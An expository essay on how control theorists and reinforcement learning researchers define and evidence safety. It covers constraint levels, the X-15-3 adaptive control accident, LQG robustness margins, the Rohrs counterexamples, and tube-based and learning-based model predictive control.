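# How control theorists and machine learning researchers have clashed over what counts as safety

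## Two fields, one problem and three meanings of "safe"

Control theory and reinforcement learning both study how to steer a system whose behaviour is partly unknown. Control theory, the older field, is a branch of engineering and applied mathematics that developed through work on aircraft, factories and chemical plants. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers in both fields now build learned software for machines that can hurt people, so both have had to decide what "safe" means and what evidence would show it. Control theorists have tended to ask for a proof that stated limits hold under stated assumptions, while machine learning researchers have tended to ask for measured performance on shared tests or a working demonstration.

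### A vehicle and a wall

A small vehicle must drive up to a line two metres short of a wall and stop there. Its state describes its situation at one moment, such as its position and speed. Its action is the command to the motor and brakes. A disturbance is an outside influence on its motion, such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. The controller, which RL researchers call a policy, is the rule that turns sensor readings into an action. A model is a formula or simulation that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

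*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by seven researchers from both fields, explains that the two fields write their models differently. Control theorists usually write sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ, where the next state is a fixed function of state and action plus a disturbance w. RL researchers write sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ), where the next state is drawn at random from a probability distribution. Both can describe the same vehicle, but the control version makes it natural to ask how large w can get and plan for the worst case, while the RL version leads more naturally to averages.

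The task also needs a score. In control this is usually a cost, which the controller should keep small and which is zero when the vehicle is on the line. In RL it is a reward, which is the cost with its sign reversed. Safe RL is reinforcement learning that also tries to respect safety limits, during training, after it, or both. Researchers in safe RL use "cost" to mean a tally of safety violations, which they keep separate from the reward.

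"Safety" can mean either stability or constraint satisfaction. A system is stable if it stays near its target, or returns to it after a disturbance. A constraint is a limit, such as "never closer than half a metre to the wall". *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) illustrates the difference with an oven, where staying below 400°F is a constraint and settling at 200°F is stability. A stable system can still violate a constraint. The oven could exceed 400°F before settling at 200°F, and a vehicle could hit the wall before coming to rest on its target line.

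The usual tool for proving stability is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises under the controller. If the vehicle's controller halves the remaining gap to the line at every step and nothing disturbs the vehicle, the square of the gap is a Lyapunov function. It falls to a quarter of its value at each step, which proves without any testing that the vehicle converges on the line.

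Now suppose gusts can shift the vehicle by up to half a metre per step. If it is at most one metre past the line, halving leaves at most half a metre of overshoot and the gust adds at most another half. The vehicle therefore never gets more than one metre past the line, and always stays at least a metre from the wall. This kind of argument rests on a certificate, a mathematical object whose existence proves a safety property. The guarantee depends on the assumption about gusts. Gusts of one and a half metres could push a vehicle standing on the line 1.5 metres past it after one step and 2.25 metres after two, far enough to hit the wall.

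Real certificates are much harder to find than this one. Vernade and colleagues say that thousands of papers on adaptive control, in which controllers retune themselves while they run, are mainly about constructing Lyapunov functions.

### A shared root and a split

Both fields build on dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s for choosing actions whose effects unfold over time. It uses the fact that the value of a state equals the best immediate reward plus the value of wherever the system lands next:

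V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ · E V*(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. An engineer who has V* and a model can pick the best action by looking one step ahead. But the computation needed to find V* grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state, so RL researchers approximate V* from experience, often with neural networks, and control theorists rely on extra structure in the model.

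In one well-understood case, the two fields' main functions coincide. When the model is linear and known and the cost is quadratic, the lowest achievable future cost is itself a Lyapunov function, because it drops at each step by exactly the cost incurred. The optimal controller is therefore also stable. This result depends on the model being right, and control theorists have many examples of designs that are optimal on paper but fragile in use. Vernade and colleagues accordingly describe optimality as historically secondary to stability in control, whereas RL is "almost synonymous with seeking optimality".

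They trace the split to where each field did its work. RL developed in computer science, on simulators, where a program can try something millions of times and a crash does no damage. Its researchers cared about how fast an algorithm converged, how little data it needed and how well it balanced trying new actions against using known good ones. Control theorists worked on physical plants, and worried about stability, constraints, unmodelled disturbances, scarce data and computing the answer in time. Failures of early adaptive controllers gave them more reason for caution.

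On this account, a valuable contribution in control typically needs a formal certificate for the real system. In RL, success more often means solving a complicated task that had defeated classical approaches, or scoring highly on a benchmark, a shared task and scoring rule that researchers use to rank methods. This is a generalisation by insiders, not a measurement, but the authors come from both fields, so it is harder to dismiss as one side's caricature.

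Their own example shows the limits of both kinds of evidence. The Half-Cheetah is a simulated two-legged robot, and the standard benchmark task is to make it run as far as possible. Vernade and colleagues used a common RL algorithm to train a policy, which learned to run after about 200,000 steps. They then halved the damping in the six joints, as lubrication might, and performance dropped drastically. The earlier score was accurate only for the original damping. Putting an adaptive controller underneath the learned policy restored the running. To get the controller working, though, they had to change its adaptive rule in a way that gave up its theoretical guarantees for linear systems, so their evidence that it worked was again a measurement.

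### Three levels of safety

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review meant to give the two communities a common vocabulary, sort safety requirements into three levels. Each starts from a constraint function c that is positive whenever the system breaks a limit. For the vehicle, c could be half a metre minus the distance to the wall. From strongest to weakest, with k counting the steps of a run:

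- Level III is the hard constraint: c(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 at every step k. It must hold for every disturbance that the assumptions allow.
- Level II is the chance constraint: Pr[c(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0] ≥ p at every step k, for some chosen probability p such as 0.95.
- Level I only encourages safety. One version relaxes the limit to c(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ) ≤ ε and adds a penalty that grows with the slack ε. The other is the expected-cost constraint, E[Σₖ c(sₖ, aₖ, wₖ)] ≤ d, which caps the average total per run at a threshold d.

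In the expected-cost version, RL researchers normally use a cost c that is never negative, often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. If c could go negative, a long stretch of driving far from the wall could offset the cost of a collision.

Most safe RL work adopted that version. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which maximises expected reward subject to limits on expected cost. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed standardising on constrained RL for safe exploration, with the CMDP as its framework. They argued mostly against the alternative of subtracting a penalty for danger from the reward. If the penalty is too low, the system learns unsafe behaviour; if it is too high, the system may learn nothing; and the designer can't check the right value beforehand. With a constraint, the designer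 can specify the limit directly. This is a good reason to separate safety from the task, but not a reason to constrain only the average cost, and they note that the framework can be extended to chance constraints.

The level a method reaches depends largely on how much its designers knew at the start. In the review by Brunke and colleagues, methods that begin with a physical model and learn only what the model leaves uncertain typically reach Level II or III, while RL methods that begin with no model mostly stay at Level I. Methods that add a safety filter also typically reach Level II or III. The filter lets a learned action through if the system can still be kept safe afterwards, and otherwise replaces it.

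Meeting the stronger levels can reduce performance. Robust model predictive control (a method that plans a short way ahead with a model, applies the first action and plans again) can guarantee hard constraints for all disturbances within a known bound. But it must always plan for the worst of them, and Brunke and colleagues say this usually makes it perform poorly. If an engineer assumes very large gusts, the vehicle will stop a long way from the line.

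### One hundred runs

Suppose the vehicle makes 100 runs of 1,000 steps each. In 99 of them it never enters the half-metre margin. In the remaining run it enters the margin and scrapes along the wall for 500 steps. The average is 500 ÷ 100 = 5 violating steps per run, so the controller meets an expected-cost limit of 25. It also meets a requirement that 95% of runs be clean, because 99% are. It fails the hard constraint, because even one violating step breaks it.

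*Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) gives the limit of 25 as the threshold used in previous work on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks that Ray and colleagues released. The paper uses a stricter threshold of 0 in its own experiments.

Different patterns of violation change the verdicts:

| Pattern over 100 runs | Average violating steps per run | Average at most 25 | At least 95% of runs clean | No violations |
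|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 clean runs, one with 500 violating steps | 5 | pass | pass | fail |
| Five violating steps in every run | 5 | pass | fail | fail |
| 97 clean runs, three with 1,000 violating steps | 30 | fail | pass | fail |

The top two rows have the same average but describe very different vehicles. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects to the expected-cost constraint because it treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, which can lead to riskier behaviour. The paper proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

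Requiring a whole run to be clean is also stricter than requiring each step to be safe with the same probability. Brunke and colleagues' chance constraint applies to each step separately, while "95% of runs clean" applies to the whole run. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call the whole-run form a joint chance constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. If every step is safe with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, only about 37% of 1,000-step runs will be clean.

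Wachi and colleagues give an inequality under which the chance of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violating steps. Holding that expected number to 0.05 would therefore guarantee that at least 95% of runs have no violations, but holding it to 25 gives no such guarantee, because a probability can't exceed one. More generally, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a suitable choice of cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two formulations are "not equivalent".

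For some quantities, the running total is the right thing to limit. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, name fuel and total exposure, and call hard safety at every state "a stronger contract". *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must not use more energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charger. These examples justify adding up over the steps of a run but not averaging over runs, because spare charge on one trip doesn't help a driver who runs out on another. One of the seven formulations in Wachi and colleagues' survey limits the total without averaging over runs, requiring each run to stay within budget with probability one.

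The choice of level also determines what can count as evidence. A tester can estimate an average or a percentage by running the vehicle many times, although rare disasters make the estimate unreliable. If a run like the bad one happens once in a hundred on average, more than a third of all batches of 100 runs will contain none, and the tester will record a perfect score. One violation is enough to show that a hard constraint doesn't hold, but clean runs can't prove that it always does, however many there are. A proof has to cover all the allowed disturbances at once, so people who want hard constraints usually end up wanting theorems. They still need to measure the weather to find out whether gusts really stay below half a metre.

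### Exceptions on both sides

Many RL researchers prove theorems, often about regret, a central quantity in RL theory. Regret is the total reward that a learner loses while learning, compared with the best policy. Theorists have proved bounds on it for several classes of algorithm. These bounds are guarantees about reward, so a vehicle with low regret may still hit the wall a few times. The most popular algorithms with neural networks have no such guarantees, as Vernade and colleagues acknowledge.

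RL has safety theorems too, but they are unevenly distributed. Wachi and colleagues tabulate representative methods and mark which ones have a proof of safety. Six of the 18 methods that learn by live interaction under a limit on expected total cost have one. All eight methods that work under a fixed limit at every step have one, and seven of those proofs cover training as well as the finished policy. The table is not exhaustive, but it fits the idea that the type of evidence is linked to the definition of safety.

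Control engineers test on hardware, sometimes under conditions that their theorems do not cover. Mestres and colleagues at Caltech proved that, with high probability, their training method keeps constraint violations within a bound that depends on the errors in its estimates. They then ran the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a small Crazyflie drone, which flew between waypoints without collisions. They state that the version they ran on the robots does not meet some of the theorems' assumptions, so the proof applies to a somewhat different algorithm from the one they tested.

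## Accidents and counterexamples behind control's demand for proof

In the 1950s aircraft began to fly so high and fast that no single fixed controller suited the whole flight. A tail surface that barely turns an aircraft in thin air can turn it violently at lower altitudes, so engineers tried adaptive control. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021) trace seventy years of the field in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*. The field's early failures help explain why control theorists distrust a controller that has merely worked so far.

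### The MIT rule

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed what engineers came to call the MIT rule. It compares the aircraft's output y with the output yₘ of a reference model, a formula for how the aircraft ought to respond. The difference e = y − yₘ is the tracking error, and a controller setting θ changes continuously according to

dθ/dt = −k · e · ∂e/∂θ

where k sets the speed of adaptation. The product e · ∂e/∂θ is the slope of ½e², so the rule moves θ in whichever direction reduces the squared error. This is gradient descent, the idea behind the training of neural networks today.

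However, a new setting takes time to affect the output, and Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the rule can become unstable when adjustment lags far enough behind measurement. In a simplified example, suppose θ starts one unit too high, and at each step the controller subtracts 1.5 times the error it measures. With no lag, the error runs 1, −0.5, 0.25 and shrinks toward zero. If every measurement is one step old, the controller corrects for an error that has since changed, and the same rule gives 1, −0.5, −2, −1.25, 1.75, 3.63, with swings that keep growing.

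During the 1960s several researchers replaced the gradient with a rule derived from a Lyapunov function. In the simplest case the tracking error obeys de/dt = −a·e + b·θ̃·φ, where θ̃ is the setting θ minus its ideal value, φ is a measured signal such as the pilot's command, and a and b are positive. Take V = ½(e² + (b/γ)·θ̃²), which includes both errors, and let the setting follow dθ/dt = −γ·e·φ. The two terms containing θ̃ cancel, leaving dV/dt = −a·e². V can never rise, so neither error can grow without bound. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the MIT rule had only part of a Lyapunov function, because it included the tracking error but not the parameter error.

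By the end of the 1970s, theorists had stability proofs for a wide range of adaptive schemes. The cancellation works only if the tracking error responds to the parameter error θ̃ exactly as the equation describes.

### The X-15-3 accident

Honeywell's MH-96, one of the most ambitious early adaptive controllers, flew without any such proof. Only X-15-3 carried it, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. The MH-96 adjusted its gain, meaning how strongly it reacted to a given error. It raised the gain until the aircraft's controls began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and then kept the oscillation below a preset size. Pilots got almost the same response in nearly all aerodynamic flight conditions, and the designers didn't need accurate aerodynamic data beforehand.

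NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) credits the system with "high reliability" over 65 flights, the first on 20 December 1961, but also lists defects. A pilot's commands could lower the gain at a bad moment, and sometimes the gain exceeded the critical value and the aircraft's motions diverged.

The 65th flight, on 15 November 1967, killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. If each flight carried the same independent risk, the 64 earlier flights without a loss were compatible, at 95% confidence, with a loss rate as high as one aircraft in every 22 flights.

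Engineers disagree about what part adaptation played. In the 2008 conference paper *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96. They modeled an electrical disturbance early in the flight as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain began to oscillate. They then replaced the MH-96 with a "provably correct" Lyapunov-based controller, which recovered from the same fault. They concluded that all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely if it had carried such controllers.

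The simulation shows that a fault of this size, combined with the MH-96, is enough to produce something like the accident, but not that this is what happened. Dydek and colleagues stated that no flight-recorded data from the crash were available, and they took the order of events from the radio transcript. Their model did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking manoeuvre or the pilot's recovery from the spin. The claim about all 200 flights goes even further beyond what the simulation shows. The simulated fault was a loss of control effectiveness, which the new controller's equations explicitly allow for, and a simple feedback loop, which can't misread an instrument, stood in for the pilot. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky were more guarded in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), where they offered "how and what if" scenarios for how controller and aircraft might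 have interacted.

NASA's later investigators had telemetry from the flight, including the history of the MH-96's gains. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, attribute the loss of control to failures in electrical power, flight control and instrumentation, which affected both the aircraft's motion and the pilot's decisions. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence almost second by second:

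- 10:31:07, a minute after launch: the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip starts arcing and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.
- 10:31:34: with malfunction lights on, Adams switches the main attitude display to a rarely used mode. The aircraft soon begins a slow drift in yaw.
- 10:33:01: ground control, whose telemetry has been erratic, tells Adams that the heading looks "real good".
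- 10:34:01: Adams reports a spin.
- 10:34:37: out of the spin but now in an inverted dive, the aircraft enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, with the control surfaces swinging to their stops at full speed.
- 10:34:54: the aircraft starts to break up.

On this account Adams, under an extremely heavy workload, probably read the display as if it were still in its normal mode, and ground control could have saved the flight by aborting it. The investigators also blame management for not requiring environmental tests of the probe. It was operating on a high-altitude flight for the first time, so the earlier flights could not have exposed that fault.

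The limit cycle began 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin. But Barshi and colleagues conclude that the MH-96, the adaptive flight control system, induced this oscillation and that the resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. They also say the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain. They count the design of its adaptive gain control among the contributing factors because it let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. They add that the oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he switched to manual control. Because the accident had so many causes, it is a poor argument against adaptation in general, but a better one against treating 64 good flights as proof that the whole aircraft was safe.

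### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Optimal control also ran into trouble in the 1970s. Its leading design method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, assumes a linear model, a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise. An LQG controller combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements and a model, with a feedback law that acts on the estimate as if it were the true state. No controller has a lower average cost for the assumed model and noise.

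Safonov and Fan (1997) recall that early attempts to use linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control disappointed its supporters. In one classified study, an LQG controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft ended by recommending "common sense pragmatic techniques" to repair designs based on pure theory. Safonov and Fan believe the designers had paid too little attention to stability margins, which measure how wrong a model can be before the controlled system becomes unstable.

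When sensors measure the full state, no filter is needed and the margins are wide. Wong proved in 1975 that the system would then remain stable even if an actuator's strength fell by half or rose without limit. MIT's lecture notes *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* still teach the guaranteed robustness of these full-state controllers. Doyle's *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (1978), whose entire abstract is "There are none," showed that adding a Kalman filter to the loop removes the guarantee.

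The proof is a system with two state variables, which Tu (2017) works through in detail:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w  
dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w  
y = x₁ + v

The controller measures only y and sets u. The noise w has intensity σ, and the noise v has intensity 1. The actuator's true strength is m, which the designer assumes is 1. The controller is designed to minimise the long-run average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². Solving the standard equations gives a feedback gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the designer sets both q and σ to 60, the square roots are 8 and both gains are 10.

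Whether the controlled system is stable depends on the roots of its characteristic polynomial, which for these gains is

s⁴ + 16s³ + 66s² + (200m − 184)s + (101 − 100m)

Stability requires every root to have a negative real part, which is possible only if every coefficient is positive. The last coefficient is positive only when m is below 1.01. The complete test also requires m to be above about 0.93. So the controller works as designed at m = 1, but an actuator just over 1% too strong makes the system unstable. If the actuator is 2% too strong, a small deviation from the target eventually doubles about every 16 units of time.

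With both states measured, the same feedback gain gives s² + (10m − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every m above 0.2. The system would stay stable if the actuator lost almost 80% of its strength or became a hundred times too strong. The difference comes from the filter, which estimates the state partly by predicting the effects of the controller's own commands, and those predictions are based on m = 1. When the actuator is stronger, the estimate drifts from the true state and the feedback acts on the wrong values.

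The margin can be arbitrarily small. In Tu's example with both gains at 10,000, an actuator that is too strong by one part in a million is enough to cause instability. Designers get such gains by penalizing control effort only lightly or by assuming a lot of noise in the system. Doyle pointed out that engineers had often regarded these choices as ways to make a design less sensitive.

The optimality theorem was true, but it covered the plant (control theorists' word for the system under control) only when m equaled 1, and its cost function did not reward tolerance of other values. A demonstration could have missed the problem just as easily, since an actuator within 1% of its rated strength would have passed. Doyle advised more testing, saying that LQG designers, like their predecessors, would have to check the margins of every design. Control theory as a whole responded by changing what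 it tried to prove. Safonov and Fan describe the field's main concern shifting from optimality to robustness, and modern guarantees for learned controllers accordingly tend to include an explicit bound on how wrong the model may be.

### Stability proofs and hidden dynamics

Adaptive control had a similar shock soon afterwards. Charles Rohrs, then a doctoral student at MIT, and three colleagues asked what would happen if schemes with stability proofs were used on plants that differed slightly from the ones in the proofs. They presented early results in 1980. The best-known version is *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982).

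The proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which roughly counts the stages of lag between a command and its effect. Real machines always have some fast extra dynamics that the model leaves out, such as the flexing of a structure or a small delay in an actuator. For their simulations Rohrs and colleagues used the plant

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

and gave the adaptive controller a structure suited only to the first factor. The second factor looks harmless. It leaves slow signals almost unchanged, and its own motions die out about 15 times faster than those of the first. But it changes how much feedback the plant can take. With the first factor alone, an engineer could raise the feedback gain for ever and the loop would remain stable. With both, the loop goes unstable at a gain of about 17. The runs started at 0.65.

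Adaptation can push the gain up to that limit. The gain changes at a rate equal to a measured signal times the tracking error. If both contain in-step sine waves of the same frequency, their product contains sin², which averages one half instead of zero, so the gain climbs steadily while the waves last. Rohrs and colleagues proved that this part of the controller has infinite gain, meaning that no fixed multiple of its input bounds its output. The Lyapunov calculation above shows the same weakness. A disturbance δ adds a term e·δ to dV/dt = −a·e², and no term on the right-hand side drives the parameter error back towards zero.

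The journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, reports these runs on the plant above:

| Command | Disturbance at the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability seen |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
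| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | seems to settle, then unstable |
| zero | constant 3.0 | seems to settle, then unstable |

In the runs that seemed to settle, the output stayed steady for hundreds of time units while the feedback gain drifted towards its limit. Anyone watching only the output would have taken most of such a run for a successful demonstration. The scheme also had a valid stability proof, but the proof assumed no disturbance and a relative degree that the plant did not have.

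The 1982 paper reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths. In 1985 Rohrs and colleagues used values between 0.1 and 3, and explained that the time to instability grows with the inverse square of the disturbance. By that rule, the 1982 run with a constant disturbance of three millionths should have taken a trillion times as long as the run in the last row of the table, so the 1985 figures are safer to rely on. The mechanism doesn't depend on these figures, but the paper called its account of how infinite gain leads to instability "somewhat heuristic" and supported it with simulations, not hardware tests.

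The conclusions softened too. In the thesis behind the papers, Rohrs (1982) wrote that engineers could use none of the schemes "with confidence in a practical control system design". The 1985 paper accepted their use where the designer could guarantee stable control by other means, such as switching to a backup controller known to be stable. It also acknowledged that more work was needed to see how the adaptive systems then in use differed from the ones in the theory.

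The control theorist Karl Johan Åström proposed a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command contains only enough information to determine one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two. Disturbances could therefore push the pair along a line of equally good values until it reached values at which the hidden dynamics mattered. Åström's remedy was to give the plant a command that keeps it moving, but slowly enough not to excite the hidden dynamics, or to switch adaptation off when the data are uninformative. Several working systems already followed some version of the rule of thumb "don't fit a model to bad data". Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such excitation helps but did not think it cures the problem, because the useful part of the command has to be large enough to overcome the destabilising part.

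I don't think we should choose between the two explanations, because both identify a condition that the original proofs left out.

Theorists spent much of the 1980s restoring such conditions. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two main approaches. One requires commands that keep exciting the plant, and the other modifies the adaptation rule to withstand bounded disturbances and unmodelled dynamics.

### Reinforcement learning as adaptive control

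Reinforcement learning reached control engineers while this repair work was still recent. At the 1991 American Control Conference, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented it as a branch of control in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*. They observed that most adaptive control dealt with tracking, where the designer already knows the path the system should follow. Nobody can write down the right path for each limb of a walking robot, but a designer can specify that the robot should move forward, keep its balance and avoid damaging itself, which makes walking an optimal control problem. Nearly all existing adaptive methods for such problems were indirect, meaning they estimated a model and recomputed the controller from it at each step, which took a great deal of computation. A direct method adjusts the controller without building a model.

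Their main example was Q-learning, which Watkins had introduced in 1989. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it updates

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + β · [ r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

where β is a step size that shrinks over time and γ discounts later rewards. The bracket is an error signal, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one, so the update has the same general form as the adaptive laws of the 1960s.

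Q-learning also came with a theorem. Watkins had shown that, for finitely many states and actions, the estimates converge to the true values with probability one if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. Sutton and colleagues called this condition weak because any algorithm able to solve the problem would have to meet it. That is fair mathematically, but the condition is demanding on a physical machine. A vehicle half a metre from a wall, for example, would have to keep trying full throttle. The condition resembles Åström's requirement that the command keep exciting the plant. Both involve a conflict between probing a system and acting cautiously, which control theorists had known about since 1960, when Feldbaum argued that a controller for an uncertain system must do both. Machine learning researchers call much the same conflict exploration versus exploitation.

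The theorem was also limited, as Sutton and colleagues stated openly, to tables with one entry for each pair of state and action. Large problems need an approximation such as a neural network, and nobody then knew how the convergence guarantees carried over, even to the simplest linear approximations. For neural networks the evidence was a series of successful simulations. A control engineer who had followed the Rohrs affair could hardly have found that reassuring, since the proof did not cover the algorithm used in the simulations. Even where the proof applied, it guaranteed only that the estimates would eventually be good, and set no limit on what the system might do while learning.

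The two fields share mathematics, and a classical self-tuning controller does much the same job as a modern RL algorithm. Both start with a rough policy, collect data and improve it. Yet Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019), in *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, found that the fields had had relatively little contact until recently. They urged control theorists to get involved because failures of learned controllers in physical systems could be catastrophic. They also credited learning theory with newer results that bound the error after a finite amount of data, from which an engineer can judge how wrong the model may still be when the machine starts to move. Most older work on adaptive control lacked such bounds, because theorists before the 2000s had mostly proved what a system does eventually, after unlimited data.

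## Theorems on learning-based predictive control and safety filters

A machine can learn while it works and still respect hard constraints, provided its designers know how wrong their model might be. Control theorists have two main ways to do this. In the first, a controller uses what it learns to choose better actions but checks their safety against a fixed, simpler model. In the second, a safety filter checks each command from a learned policy. Much of this work builds on robust model predictive control (MPC), which leaves room in every plan for the worst disturbance.

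### Why a safe plan now guarantees one at the next step

Take again the vehicle that has to stop on a line two metres from a wall without ever coming within half a metre of it. If x is its position in metres past the line (negative on the approach), the limit is x ≤ 1.5. In the simplest model, a command u moves the vehicle u metres, and a gust w moves it up to half a metre more in either direction:

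x⁺ = x + u + w, with |w| ≤ 0.5

Here x⁺ is the position one step later. Brunke and colleagues describe tube-based MPC as the usual robust method. The planner uses a nominal model, the same equation without the gust. Its predictions will be slightly wrong, so a feedback rule corrects half of any deviation from the plan at each step. If e is the deviation, then e⁺ = 0.5e + w. Starting from zero, e can reach at most 0.5 m after one step, 0.75 m after two and 0.875 m after three, and it never reaches a full metre. The true path therefore stays within a band of known width around the planned one, which engineers call the tube. Without the feedback rule, the possible deviation would grow by half a metre at every step.

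The planner then tightens the constraint by the width of the tube. If the plan satisfies the tightened constraint, the vehicle will satisfy the original one under any allowed gust.

| Steps ahead | Largest deviation (m) | Limit on the planned position (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

Designers also make the three-step plan end in a terminal safe set, because otherwise the vehicle could stay within every limit for three steps and then have no safe move left. This is an invariant set, meaning that a simple known controller can keep the vehicle inside it for ever. Here the set runs from 1.5 m before the line to 1.5 m past it. The controller that halves the gap at every step keeps the vehicle inside, because even if it starts 1.5 m from the line, the worst gust leaves it 1.25 m away after one step. The planner subtracts the tube from this set, so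 the third planned position must be within 0.625 m of the line.

Together these conditions give recursive feasibility, meaning that if an acceptable plan exists now, one will also exist at the next step. Suppose the plan sits exactly on its limits, at 1.0, 0.75 and 0.625 m, and the worst gust arrives. The vehicle ends up at 1.5 m, which is still allowed. To form a new three-step plan, the controller can keep the rest of the old one and let the feedback rule halve the gust's effect at each step. The next two positions are then 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.0 m and 0.625 + 0.125 = 0.75 m, exactly the new limits, because each position is now one step nearer and its limit has loosened by the largest effect the gust could still have there. For the third position, the halving controller gives 0.375 m, well inside the limit of 0.625 m.

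An acceptable plan therefore exists, and the optimiser can search for a better one. The same argument applies at every later step, so the vehicle never breaks the limit as long as the first plan exists and no gust pushes it more than half a metre.

### A simple model for safety and a learned one for performance

Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues (2011), in *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, used this argument to separate safety from performance. They write the true system as

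x⁺ = Ax + Bu + g(x, u)

where the matrices A and B form a simple linear model and g is everything the model leaves out. The designer doesn't need to know g, only a bounded set W that always contains it. The tube after i steps is then

Rᵢ = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱ⁻¹W

where K is the feedback rule and ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the gust example A + BK is 0.5, which gives the widths in the table.

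The controller also uses a second model, x⁺ = Ax + Bu + O(x, u), in which the correction O is learned from data. O can be a neural network or almost any other statistical estimate. The controller runs each candidate sequence of commands through both models. It computes the cost from the learned model's predictions and checks the simple model's predictions against the tightened constraints.

Suppose the learned model predicts a steady headwind of 0.3 m per step. To land on the line, the controller aims 0.3 m past it, which the one-step limit of 1.0 m allows. If the worst tailwind gust arrives instead, the vehicle stops 0.8 m past the line, which is inaccurate but safe. If the model wrongly predicts a headwind of 3 m, correcting for it would mean aiming 3 m past the line, but the limit holds the plan to 1.0 m, so the vehicle still can't pass 1.5 m. The correction O never enters the constraints,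 so the proof of recursive feasibility holds however inaccurate O is.

Aswani and colleagues deliberately do not loosen the constraints as the learned model improves, because a learned model that doesn't match the real system can make a controller perform arbitrarily badly. The drawback is that the controller never becomes less cautious, so a vehicle that has recorded a thousand calm days still leaves room for gusts that could push it half a metre.

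On performance, they prove that the controller's actions converge in probability to those of an MPC controller that knows the true dynamics, if the data are varied enough and the learned model can represent g. The safety theorem doesn't depend on varied data. They leave open how to guarantee that the data are varied enough, which is much the same difficulty Åström raised about adaptive control.

Their most informative experiment used a quadrotor, a helicopter with four propellers. They deliberately made its learning algorithm unstable so that it would learn a wrong model, and the controller still kept the quadrotor from crashing into the ground. This tested the case that a sceptic of the theorem would raise, in which the learning fails. When the learning worked properly, the quadrotor caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it.

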